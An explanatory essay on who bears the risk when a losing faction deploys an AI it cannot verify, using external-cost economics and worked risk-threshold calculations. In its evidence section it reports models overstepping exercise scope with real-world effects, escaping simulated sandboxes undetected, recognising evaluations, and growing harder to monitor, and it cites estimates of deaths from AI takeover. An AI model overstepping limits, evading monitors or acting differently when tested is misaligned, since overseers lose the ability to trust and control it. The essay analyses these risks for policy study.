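# Who bears the risk when a faction enlists an AI it does not trust

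## The decision and the external cost

A group about to lose a conflict may be able to avoid defeat by accepting help from an artificial intelligence (AI) system whose aims it cannot verify. If it refuses, it bears the loss itself. If it accepts and the AI turns out to be dangerous, most of the harm falls on rivals, bystanders and future generations, who had no part in the decision. The economics of external costs is relevant because it deals with decisions whose costs fall partly on people other than the decision-maker. AI safety research is relevant because it deals with how highly capable AI systems could do harm that their users neither want nor can stop.

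### The case and its terms

In an invented example, a country of 40 million people is losing a war against a larger neighbour. Its general staff expects the front to hold for about ten weeks, after which the neighbour will annex two provinces and install a friendly government. A domestic company offers the cabinet an AI model that plans campaigns better than the general staff and attacks computer networks better than the country's own specialists. The model's plans win in exercises. To use it in the war, the cabinet would have to connect it to military networks, let it act against enemy systems faster than any officer can follow, and leave it running for months.

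The cabinet's own evaluators advise against using the model. In weeks of testing, they have never caught it pursuing an aim of its own, but in several trial runs it went beyond its orders. It also often recognised that it was in a trial, so they do not know how well its good conduct in the other runs predicts its conduct in real use. When ministers press them for the chance of a disaster, their guesses run from well under 1 percent to more than 10. The ministers have a much clearer idea of what will happen if they refuse to use the model. The country will lose the war, and some of them will go into exile and others to prison.

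The cabinet here is a *faction*, a state, party, army, company or group of leaders that makes decisions as a unit and may lose to a rival. Everyone outside it is an *outsider*, including the enemy's citizens and, where stated, future generations. The model is an *untrusted AI*, a system whose aims its user has reason to doubt and cannot verify. The term describes only what the user knows, so an untrusted AI may be entirely harmless. A cabinet that enlists one may win its war and never learn how large a risk it took.

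*Defeat* means that the faction loses to its human rival and no AI catastrophe happens. *Catastrophe* means that the AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control, affecting people on every side. If the AI wins the war for the faction and then permanently escapes everyone's control, the outcome still counts as catastrophe. Lesser harms, such as a cyberattack that spreads further than planned and shuts down hospitals in a third country, are serious but don't count. The deliberate use of an obedient AI for atrocities doesn't count either, because the danger comes from the faction's aims rather than from the AI.

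### Costs that others pay

In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the British economist Arthur Cecil Pigou gave the classic account of costs that one person's decision imposes on others. One of his examples was factory smoke, which dirties a town's washing and damages its buildings, though the factory owner pays for neither. Suppose an owner can save £100 a week by burning cheaper, dirtier coal, and the extra soot costs the neighbours £300 a week in laundry and cleaning. An owner who looks only at the factory's accounts burns the dirty coal, and the town as a whole is £200 a week worse off. The owner can make this choice without malice or any error in arithmetic, because the accounts omit the neighbours' costs.

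An *external cost* is a loss that a decision imposes on people whose interests the decider does not count. To *internalize* that cost is to make the decider's calculation reflect it. Pigou's best-known remedy was a tax. If the town charges the owner £300 a week for the soot, the owner goes back to clean coal out of self-interest.

The cabinet resembles the factory owner in that most of the potential harm would fall on outsiders. The world has roughly 8 billion people, about 200 elsewhere for each of the cabinet's citizens, and a catastrophe would reach all of them. A cabinet that counts only its own citizens therefore leaves out more than 99 percent of the lives at stake, even before considering future generations. But because the catastrophe is only a chance, unlike the factory's soot, outsiders who have borne the risk and been lucky have no damage to point to. The cabinet also shares in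 the loss far more heavily than an owner who breathes a little smoke, since its own citizens would die or lose their freedom along with everyone else. Even a wholly selfish government therefore has a reason for caution. The strength of that reason depends on how much worse the government considers catastrophe than defeat, and ministers who expect to be shot after a surrender may see little difference.

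Refusing the AI can also impose losses on outsiders that the faction doesn't count. The neighbour may go on to invade a third country once it has won, or millions of refugees may cross a border. A cabinet that ignores these losses underestimates the case for accepting the AI. An outside judge would have to count them as well, rather than assume that whatever the faction leaves out favours refusal.

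A cabinet that refuses also makes the rest of the world safer from a global catastrophe. Economists would call this safety a *public* good because nobody can be shut out from it and one person's enjoyment of it leaves no less for others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013), treats the reduction of existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival or its long-term potential, as a global public good whose benefits go largely to people in the future. Toby Ord, also a philosopher, argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that such protection is therefore undersupplied. A company provides too little because most of the people it protects are not its customers, and a national government does so because most of them live abroad. Even a whole generation acting together would do too little, since people not yet born can neither vote nor pay. Britain,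 for example, has less than 1 percent of the world's population, so a British government that counted only British lives would see less than a hundredth of the value of any measure that protects everyone alive.

An undersupplied good can still be supplied in part. The United States, with about 4 percent of the world's people, pays for much of the search for dangerous asteroids, presumably because the search is cheap enough that the American share of the benefit alone justifies it. The losing cabinet would have to give up far more. Its contribution to the world's safety would be its own defeat, and the 40 million people who bore that loss would get about one two-hundredth of the protection.

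Protection from asteroids also differs from restraint with dangerous AI in how countries' efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that public goods vary in this respect. If one country can deflect an asteroid, everyone is safe, however little the others do. Hirshleifer contrasted goods of that kind with the dikes of a low-lying island where each landowner builds a stretch and the sea comes in over the lowest one. Restraint with dangerous AI looks more like the dikes. If twenty governments could each enlist an untrusted AI and nineteen refuse, the world still runs whatever risk the twentieth accepts. Other things equal, the twentieth is likely to be the government closest to defeat, since it gains most from the help. A small country that is losing badly can therefore matter more to everyone's safety than its size would suggest.

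### Grounds for distrust in 2026

The case matters only if AI systems can provide such help and their developers cannot certify that it is safe. The help is plausible at least in cyber operations. In September 2026 the American developer Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released. Attackers also seem to find AI useful. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the country's cyber security centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript that the MP Liam Byrne published as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

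Certification may not be possible with current methods. The day before that hearing, the leaders of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, wrote to Burnham that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, as Faisal reported in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (2026). They added that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be enough for more capable systems. They also said, in a passage Burnham read aloud to the committee, that capabilities could outrun the ability to oversee and control them, though they said they were highly uncertain about this.

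Without a guarantee, trust has to rest on oversight, which means testing a model before use, watching it during use, and investigating when something goes wrong. AISI argued this in May, in the report behind *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, and its researchers have since tracked how well oversight is holding up. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) call a system monitorable to the extent that a monitor can catch it when it does something undesirable. They conclude that many of the properties this depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

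One such property is visible reasoning. Many models write out their thinking before they act, and a monitor can read it. A model that needs to write down less leaves the monitor less to read. AISI measured this by having models solve mathematics problems without showing any working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model in the test managed problems that would take about 6 minutes.

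AISI also told models to try to leave a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a system can reach. With the weakest containment, Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, succeeded without raising an alarm more than three times as often per attempt as earlier models. This rate counts only the attempts the model made, and it refused in 64 percent of all runs. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. Monitors also caught nearly all the cases that needed the most complicated actions. The result concerns what the model can do under instruction, so a cabinet would still want to know what it tends to do when nobody has told it to misbehave.

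In Anthropic's own tests, which used a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 overstepped its limits in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for the earlier Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

An exercise with Mythos 5 had already shown that overstepping can have consequences outside a laboratory. AISI had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, and that its actions affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice at the time, and the cyber safeguards of the public version were off. These conditions would be unusual for a commercial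 customer, but a government that wanted an AI to attack enemy networks would have to create very similar ones.

The drop from 39 percent to 3.1 percent would be more reassuring if the newer model could not tell a test from real work. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether its behaviour matches its developers' intentions, in 96 percent of cases. A model can suspect a test without acting on the suspicion, so Anthropic's investigators examined the model's internal activity during audits for cases where awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. They found strong enough signs of this in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 36 percent for the company's Opus 5.5 model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post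 by cheema (2026), objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size, or even the direction, of the effect on behaviour. This matters to the cabinet because if a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its test record overstates its reliability by an amount nobody can yet estimate.

Anthropic nevertheless rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low in November 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews such documents at length, tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but complained that such marginal risk judgements are ultimately "a function of vibes". In September, with the 5.1 models, Anthropic had raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents in cybersecurity testing.

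None of this evidence establishes that any current model has hidden hostile aims, and the refusals and the lower rate of overstepping count in the models' favour. But the evidence fits the definition of an untrusted AI fairly well, because there are reasons for doubt and no method settles them. A cabinet would also have trouble applying Anthropic's "low" to its own decision. The word has no number attached, and a model safe enough to release to customers may not be safe enough to run a cyber campaign for months with little supervision. The cabinet's evaluators would still be guessing, though perhaps within a narrower range.

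Even so, ministers have to decide at some level of risk. The faction's *private threshold* is the highest probability of catastrophe at which accepting the AI's help still serves the faction. The *social threshold* is the highest probability at which accepting still lowers expected losses for everyone counted together. If the private threshold is higher, some offers of help will look worthwhile to the cabinet but raise expected losses overall, even if the cabinet reasons carefully and its evaluators are honest. How far does leaving out other people's losses push a faction towards acceptance, and what would correct it?

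## Listing who loses what from defeat and from catastrophe

The answer depends on which losses the cabinet leaves out and how large they are compared with the ones it counts. The table below lists both kinds of loss for the country that is losing its war. Each entry compares an outcome with the same baseline, a world in which the faction escapes defeat and no AI catastrophe happens. An entry can therefore be a gain, as it is for the neighbour if the faction is defeated.

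| Who | Defeat | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Office, and possibly liberty or life | Life, or all power for good; their families suffer too |
| Ordinary members | Self-government, some territory and some lives; the country often recovers | Life, or any say over the future |
| Rivals | A gain in land, revenue and security | The same loss per person as the faction's members |
| Bystanders | Usually little, but a great deal if the victor attacks others or takes reckless risks with AI | The same loss per person, for far more people |
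| Future generations | Different borders and rulers, which later generations can often change | Never being born, or living without control; philosophers dispute how to count this |

A cabinet that cares about all its citizens counts only the top two rows, while one that cares only about its own members counts just the top row.

The entry for ordinary members under defeat draws on the record of past wars. Organski and Kugler (1977), in *The Costs of Major Wars*, followed the national power of winners, losers and neutral countries in 32 cases. The losers' power fell at first, but the effects faded over 15 to 20 years. *Demographic and Economic Consequences of Conflict* (2013), which covers the most severe wars after 1920, reports that all the countries involved recovered their population losses, and that the most developed also recovered strongly from economic destruction. Defeat can still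 do lasting harm, because a recovered population does not bring back the dead, and a country can grow rich under a government its citizens would never have chosen. A victor with capable AI might also hold a conquest for longer than past victors could. Still, most defeated nations have had a chance to recover, which extinction would not allow.

In a catastrophe the faction itself loses a great deal, unlike the factory owner, who breathes little of the factory's smoke. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith draws a similar contrast with carbon emissions in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). The harm to the emitter is usually small and delayed, while a severe AI failure could hurt the people who deployed the system badly and at once.

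Outsiders suffer as much per person and have less influence over the decision. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that future generations cannot penalise a company for harming them. The neighbour can at least threaten the cabinet with retaliation, and a bystander country can offer the cabinet money or asylum.

### Diluted losses and omitted losses

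In an extinction, each person loses their whole life, however many others die. People often describe a global catastrophe as a "shared cost", which is easy to misread because a shared fine gets smaller for each person as more people split it. Ten people sharing a £1,000 fine pay £100 each, while twenty would pay £50 each.

Many familiar external costs do work like the fine. In *Tragedy of Freedom in a Commons*, an excerpt from his 1968 essay, the ecologist Garrett Hardin imagined a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps the proceeds, but the overgrazing hurts every herd, so he bears "only a fraction" of the damage. Suppose the extra animal earns its owner £100 and does £300 of damage, spread evenly over 100 herdsmen. The owner gains £97 and the group loses £200. With 1,000 herdsmen, the owner's share of the damage would fall from £3 to 30 pence.

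Suppose a faction contains *n* of the world's *N* people. If a fixed loss *L* is spread evenly over everyone, the faction bears (*n*/*N*) × *L*, which shrinks as *N* grows. If each person instead loses an amount *l*, the faction loses *n* × *l*, whatever the size of *N*, and the world loses *N* × *l*. The faction's share of the total is *n*/*N* in both cases, which is probably why people confuse them. The cabinet's share is half of one percent, but in a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people, that share is 40 million lives, which is everyone the cabinet is supposed to protect.

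Extinction harms everyone in the way a public good benefits everyone, in that one person's death in a global catastrophe does not reduce another person's loss. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, counts these losses correctly in a model of two competitors racing to deploy advanced AI. Each competitor loses an amount *D* if the technology brings ruin, so the total loss is 2*D*. A competitor that fully accounts for its own loss still overlooks the other's loss of *D*.

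Each person's own loss from catastrophe is large enough to justify a good deal of caution by itself. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the roughly $10 million at which American agencies value a life when they judge safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per head. This figure does not include losses to people in other countries.

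Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley also illustrate this omission in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They consider measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the American government under $400 billion over ten years, and assume these would cut the risk of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by a tenth of a percentage point. That would save an expected 181,500 American lives, worth at least $646 billion after discounting, so the measures would be worth funding even if benefits to people abroad were ignored. If the same reduction in risk cost $1 trillion, it would be too expensive for the United States alone on these conservative figures, though a coalition of countries could split the bill and come out ahead. People abroad benefit in both cases, but leaving them out changes the decision only when the cost is $1 trillion.

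If the AI carries a 1 percent chance of human extinction, the expected toll is 80 million people worldwide, including 400,000 of the country's citizens. Unlike the herdsman, who barely feels the damage he does, a cabinet that weighs those 400,000 deaths honestly takes a large loss into account, but it still leaves out more than 79 million expected deaths abroad. A company with 5,000 employees would leave out nearly all 80 million, since only 50 of the expected deaths are among its employees.

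Carlsmith notes that a single deployment may add little to the chance of a severe disaster, while small risks from many deployments accumulate. If twenty governments each accept an independent 1 percent risk of a disaster that would harm everyone, the world faces a risk of about 18 percent.

### Leaders with little more to lose

So far this section has treated the cabinet as acting for its citizens. Ministers may also be thinking about themselves, and for some of them defeat is nearly as bad as catastrophe. If a minister expects a 90 percent chance of execution after a surrender, extinction would raise his chance of death by only 10 percentage points. For a schoolteacher in the same country with a 1 percent chance of dying after the surrender, it would raise that chance by 99 points. If the minister decides for both of them by his own prospects, the teacher's loss is as external to his decision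 as a foreigner's, even though she belongs to the faction and may have voted for him.

Such fears are sometimes justified, given what has happened to some deposed rulers, and governments under pressure do not reliably put their citizens first. In discussing nuclear war, Shulman and Thornley observe that leaders often have selfish incentives for brinkmanship and may act irrationally. Carlsmith notes that many people have risked their lives for power, military victory or a cause, and thinks some actors may knowingly accept a real risk of dying, though probably not an overwhelming one.

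Even a minister who expects to die in a defeat may prefer it to catastrophe. He may have children, whom the neighbour would probably spare but extinction would kill. He may want his country to outlive him, even under foreign rule. A soldier's willingness to die for his country gives him no reason to risk the country itself, and a minister with the same sense of duty would see defeat as much the smaller loss. The danger is greatest with leaders who expect to die in a defeat and care little about anyone who would survive them.

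### What defeat does for and to outsiders

When the neighbour annexes the two provinces, it gains the mines, farmland and tax revenue that the cabinet loses, so for the world as a whole that part of the defeat is a transfer. The *net social loss of defeat* is what the faction loses, minus what others gain, plus what others lose. Suppose the country loses 100 units from defeat, of which 30 are property and revenue that pass to the neighbour, and third countries lose another 10 because of refugees and broken trade. The net social loss is then 80. The cabinet counts 100, so it overstates by a quarter how much the world would gain if the country escaped defeat.

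The size of the transfer is hard to know. It depends on the difference between the neighbour's position if it wins and its position if it loses. Organski and Kugler found that major wars changed the power of winners only marginally, but they compared winners before and after a war. A country can end a war no stronger than it began and still be far better off than if it had surrendered. Some losses also bring the victor no matching gain, such as the years a dead conscript would have lived or the misery of an exile.

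Whether a conqueror's gains should count at all is a moral question, which economists have debated in the case of crime. Gary Becker's 1968 analysis of punishment subtracted the offender's gain from the victim's loss. George Stigler objected two years later that society has no evident reason to value what someone gains from a murder. An outside judge who agrees with Stigler would not count the stolen provinces as a gain to the neighbour, which would raise the net social loss in the example from 80 to 110. The judge would probably still count the relief of the neighbour's conscripts at going home.

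Harm to outsiders can far exceed these amounts. If the neighbour intends to exterminate a minority that lives in several countries, people outside the faction might lose 200 units from its defeat instead of 10. Even after subtracting all of the neighbour's gains, the net social loss would be 270, almost three times what the cabinet stands to lose. A judge who counted everyone would then have more reason to save the faction than the faction itself has, and might therefore accept more risk from the AI.

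If the neighbour would itself enlist an untrusted AI, the cabinet's refusal to do so may not keep the world safe. This danger needs its own entry, because defeat as defined here involves no AI catastrophe. If the neighbour's victory would add 2 percentage points to the chance of extinction, the expected toll would be 160 million people, four times the population the cabinet governs. However, this entry should count only the risk that refusal adds. If the neighbour would run its AI whether or not the cabinet accepted help, refusal does not cause that danger, and a second untrusted AI might make it worse.

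Defeat would matter most if it left a small group ruling the world with the help of obedient AI. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson compares that outcome with a seizure of power by AI systems themselves and leans towards thinking the human version worse. He argues that people ruthless enough to seize the world may be vengeful or sadistic, whereas developers train AI systems to be kind and can watch them closely as they learn. He also gives reasons for doubt. A takeover would show that much of the AI's training had failed, its values could be stranger than any human's, and future models may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward success rather than decency. The case that AI rulers would be kinder relies heavily on how present models behave, which is weak evidence about systems that have seized power.

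Even if Davidson is right, the argument applies to few wars. A neighbour that wants two provinces does not threaten to rule the world, but a losing government has an obvious motive to say it does. A claim that defeat would harm the world therefore needs support from someone who would not gain from using the AI. If the cabinet would itself use an obedient AI to dominate its neighbours after victory, those neighbours gain from its defeat, and the net social loss from that defeat is smaller than it looks, perhaps even negative.

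### Extinction, lost control and regional disaster

The share of a catastrophe's harm that falls on outsiders also depends on the kind of catastrophe. Suppose the neighbour has 120 million people. The next table counts only people now alive and weights them equally.

| Catastrophe | Own citizens harmed | Outsiders harmed | External share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 40 million die | 7.96 billion die | 99.5% |
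| Lasting loss of control, with no deaths | 40 million lose control | 7.96 billion lose control | 99.5% |
| Regional disaster that kills one in ten in both countries | 4 million die | 12 million die | 75% |

The regional figures depend on geography. An AI that turned on the general staff's own command network might kill mainly the faction's soldiers, while malware that escaped into the neighbour's hospitals would kill mainly outsiders. A disaster confined to one country would not count as a catastrophe here, because the term requires harm on every side. In the even case, a selfish cabinet would count a quarter of the deaths in its calculation, compared with half of one percent in an extinction. It would therefore guard much better against regional disasters than against global ones. Other countries may also pay for some of the rebuilding after a regional disaster, so the faction would not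 bear all of that cost.

Lasting loss of control has the same external share as extinction in the table, but the loss per person is much less certain. Survivors might live in comfort with no power over their future, or in misery. A citizen of a dictatorship, who already had little say, might lose less than the dictator. Many people might also die. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, roughly estimates that half of all living people would die if misaligned AI systems seized power. The estimate combines a 25 percent chance of extinction with an average death rate of about 35 percent if humanity survives.

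The estimate of one half depends heavily on the assumption that the AI would probably care at least slightly about keeping people alive, because doing so would take almost none of its resources. A commenter on the post put the chance of even slight concern at 10 to 15 percent at most. The notes are labeled low-effort and speculative, so the cabinet should treat the half as a guess. If it is right, an AI takeover would mean 20 million expected deaths at home and nearly 4 billion abroad, and the survivors would be powerless.

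### Whether future people count

Extinction and near-extinction have similar death tolls. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the surviving 1 percent could rebuild, while extinction would end a history that might have gone on for a very long time. He expected most people to think the reverse.

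On that view, the bottom cell of the catastrophe column outweighs all the others. If extinction prevents only ten further generations of today's size, it removes 80 billion future lives on top of the 8 billion people alive today. Greaves and MacAskill go further in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. They start from the claims that the future is vast in expectation and that consequences matter equally whenever they occur, and conclude that the most important feature of what people do today is its effect on the far future, as Thornley explains in a *Summary* of the paper.

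Holders of a person-affecting view reply that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. They leave the bottom cell empty for extinction because people who never exist cannot be worse off. They may also have to leave it empty for lasting loss of control. A world under AI control would bring different couples together, and after a few generations everyone alive would be someone who would not otherwise have been born. If their lives are worth living, a strict person-affecting view implies that they have lost nothing. Parfit called this the non-identity problem, and many people find the implication hard to accept. A judge who rejects that implication but still gives no weight to people who never exist would enter a large future loss under lost control and none under extinction.

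For a faction deciding about an untrusted AI, counting future generations changes the size of the external loss much more than its share, which is already 99.5 percent for a global catastrophe when only the living count. Analyses that count only the living still disagree about how much danger is acceptable. Jones sets the term for future generations to zero in his main calculation and still finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of national output on reducing the risk from AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also considers only existing people, but finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. He compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. The mathematician Olle Häggström criticises the narrow focus on people alive today, and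 notes that some of Bostrom's cases favour an immediate launch even with a 95 percent chance of doom.

Bostrom's conclusion does not apply to the losing cabinet's choice just because the cabinet ignores future people. In his comparison to an operation, the patient who takes the risk is also the one who may be cured. An AI that only wins a war would expose bystanders to the risk for someone else's benefit, with no comparable benefit to them.

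Even a government that ignores foreigners may care about its own future citizens. If the country kept its present share of the world's population, one in 200 of those 80 billion future people would be its citizens. That is 400 million people, ten times its present population, and a government that counts them has a far stronger self-interested reason to fear extinction.

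## Calculating how much risk the faction and the world would accept

The cabinet needs probabilities as well as losses to decide whether to accept the AI's help. Let *q* be the chance of defeat if the faction refuses, and *q*′ the chance of defeat if it accepts and no catastrophe happens. *D* is the loss from defeat, *C* is the loss from catastrophe, and *c* is the chance of catastrophe if the faction accepts. We first assume that refusal carries no risk of catastrophe, which would be false if the rival were about to run a similar AI.

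### Deriving the threshold

A faction that refuses can lose only through defeat, so its expected loss is *qD*. A faction that accepts faces catastrophe with probability *c*. With probability 1 − *c* it escapes catastrophe, and then it still loses the war with probability *q*′. Its expected loss is

*cC* + (1 − *c*)*q*′*D*

Accepting reduces expected losses if this sum is smaller than *qD*. The threshold is the value of *c* at which the two are equal. Multiplying out the bracket gives

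*cC* + *q*′*D* − *cq*′*D* = *qD*

Moving *q*′*D* to the right and collecting the terms in *c* gives

*c*(*C* − *q*′*D*) = (*q* − *q*′)*D*

Dividing both sides by the first bracket gives the threshold, *c*∗:

*c*∗ = (*q* − *q*′)*D* / (*C* − *q*′*D*)

The numerator is the expected loss that the AI's help would spare the decider if it carried no risk of catastrophe. The denominator is the loss from catastrophe, minus a correction for cases where the country would have been defeated if catastrophe had not destroyed it first. When defeat is much less bad than catastrophe, this correction is small and the threshold is close to (*q* − *q*′) × *D*/*C*.

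The same formula gives the private threshold when *D* and *C* are the faction's own losses, and the social threshold when they are everyone's losses, with *D* as the net social loss of defeat.

### A worked example

Suppose the losing country has 50 million people, in a world of 8,000 million. Its chance of defeat is 60 percent without the AI and 10 percent with the AI's help. A *life-equivalent* is a loss as bad as one death, and the losses and gains below are in millions of life-equivalents. If defeated, the country loses 5, which could mean 5 million deaths, every citizen losing a tenth of what their remaining life is worth to them, or some mixture. The rival gains 2, so the net social loss is 3. Catastrophe means extinction, a loss of 50 for the country and 8,000 for the world.

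| Whose losses count | *D* | *C* | Calculation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The faction's | 5 | 50 | 2.5 / 49.5 | 5.1% |
| Everyone's | 3 | 8,000 | 1.5 / 7,999.7 | 0.019% |
| Only the leaders', if they find defeat as bad as catastrophe | 1 | 1 | 0.5 / 0.9 | 56% |

The last row uses the leaders' own loss from either outcome as its unit. The faction would accept a risk of about 1 in 20, while a judge who counted everyone would accept only about 1 in 5,300.

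If the AI carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, the faction's expected loss from accepting the offer is about 1 million life-equivalents, half from catastrophe and half from the remaining chance of defeat. Its expected loss from refusing is 3 million, so a cabinet that works only for its citizens should accept. For the world as a whole, the expected loss is 1.8 million if the faction refuses and about 80 million if it accepts.

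The social threshold of 0.019 percent is low, but governments regulate risks of that size all the time. Shulman and Thornley put road deaths in the United States at about 41,000 a year in a population of 330 million, so 0.019 percent is roughly an average American's chance of dying on the road in eighteen months. Some may still object that nobody should base decisions on tiny probabilities multiplied by enormous losses. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, but he declines to call such a risk forbidden on that ground alone because decision theorists still dispute this kind of multiplication. The dispute matters less at 0.019 percent, which is nearly 200 times as large as one in a million.

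### Why the thresholds differ

The private threshold is about 270 times the social one because the cabinet ignores both the rival's gain from defeating it and deaths abroad in a catastrophe. If the cabinet subtracted the rival's gain but still ignored deaths abroad, its threshold would fall from 5.1 to 3.0 percent. If it also counted deaths abroad but still ignored the rival's gain, its threshold would fall to 0.031 percent. Nearly all of the gap therefore comes from ignoring deaths among the 7.95 billion people outside the country.

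A faction's size does not affect its own threshold as long as its losses from defeat and catastrophe grow in proportion. A company of 5,000 employees that would lose a tenth as much from bankruptcy as from extinction would also accept a 5.1 percent risk. But the company's survival matters far less to the world than a country's. If its rivals gained two-fifths of what it lost, as in the war, the social threshold would be about 1 in 53 million. For an alliance of half the world's population with the same proportions, the social threshold would be 1.5 percent, less than a third of the private one. Ignoring the harm to outsiders distorts the decisions of small factions most, including companies whose founders think they are risking only their own lives.

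The leaders' 56 percent comes instead from treating defeat as equal to catastrophe, and would be just as high if the country contained the whole human race. If the minister with a 90 percent chance of execution after a surrender and the schoolteacher with a 1 percent chance of dying each cared only about survival, *D*/*C* would be 0.9 for him and 0.01 for her, and the formula would give thresholds of 49 percent and 0.5 percent.

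### Changing the inputs

Nobody can measure most of these inputs precisely, so the next table shows how far the thresholds move when the inputs change. Each row changes the running example in one respect.

| Change | Private threshold | Social threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1% | 0.019% |
| The AI lowers the chance of defeat only to 50% | 1.1% | 0.0038% |
| Defeat is 95% likely without the AI | 8.6% | 0.032% |
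| Defeat costs the faction 25, and the world 23 | 26% | 0.14% |
| The judge gives no weight to the rival's gain | 5.1% | 0.031% |
| Defeat also costs third countries 10 | 5.1% | 0.081% |
| Catastrophe is half as bad for everyone | 10% | 0.038% |
| Ten future generations count, at home and abroad | 0.45% | 0.0017% |

If a general staff discovers that the war is going worse than it thought, both it and the outside judge have a reason to accept more risk, but the staff's threshold stays about 270 times the judge's. The weaker side still faces real pressure to take risks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that automated decisions about launching nuclear weapons might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

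The threshold is highest when the AI would turn certain defeat into certain victory. It then equals *D*/*C*, which is 10 percent for the faction and 0.0375 percent for the world. The threshold can be higher only if the decider believes defeat would be worse than assumed here. If the enemy would kill half the population, the private threshold rises to 26 percent, and people facing massacre may find even that figure too low.

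The social threshold also rises if defeat would harm outsiders, but it rarely reaches the faction's. For it to reach the faction's 5.1 percent, the country's defeat would have to do the world 800 million life-equivalents of harm. A conquest that led to global tyranny might do that much harm, but the loss of two provinces would not. Häggström reports that Aaronson would accept a 2 percent chance of extinction from continued AI development because he thinks AI might save humanity from other dangers. In the running example, the net social loss from defeat would have to be about 320 million life-equivalents, rather than 3 million, to justify a 2 percent risk.

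If the cabinet gives no weight to foreigners but counts ten future generations of its own citizens, it adds 500 million people to what the country could lose, which lowers the country's threshold from 5.1 to 0.45 percent. This assumes that later generations would recover from a defeat. A patriot who believed that foreign rule would last for centuries would also have to increase *D*.

Giving even a little weight to foreigners also lowers the threshold sharply. Suppose the cabinet gives each outsider 1 percent of the weight it gives a citizen. The world's other 7,950 million people then add the equivalent of 79.5 million citizens to its loss from catastrophe, more than its own population does, and the threshold drops to 1.9 percent. At a weight of 10 percent it drops to 0.28 percent. Governments sometimes count foreigners in full. Shulman and Thornley point out that the Biden administration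 included harm to people abroad in its official estimate of the damage from carbon dioxide. A government at war may give foreigners less weight, especially the enemy's citizens.

### Is self-interest enough?

This argument may seem to exaggerate the importance of the external cost. A faction with a threshold of 5 percent is hardly reckless, and a country that loses control of its AI will suffer with everyone else. Rendall and colleagues argue from this kind of self-interest that the United States should not race China to superintelligence, because a system that escaped control could dominate the world in place of the state that built it. A minister who compares only victory with defeat has set *c* to zero, which is a mistake even from a selfish point of view.

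*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case with game theory. It assumes that a state which races instead of pausing runs a 15 percent risk of disaster. Pausing then serves each state's own interest if the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence is large enough relative to the value of winning safely. The war example gives the same result at that level of risk. Fifteen percent is about three times the faction's threshold, and the cabinet would accept it only if defeat were at least 29 percent as bad for the country as extinction. But the paper's result depends on the assumed 15 percent, and at 1 percent the faction in the example would accept the risk.

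Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit case for prevention also rests on self-interest. They estimate that an American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in a nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster in the next decade, around ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They calculate that the benefits of their $400 billion package of safety measures are more than five times its cost, using what they consider a better estimate of how much risk it would remove. With a less conservative value of life and discount rate, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

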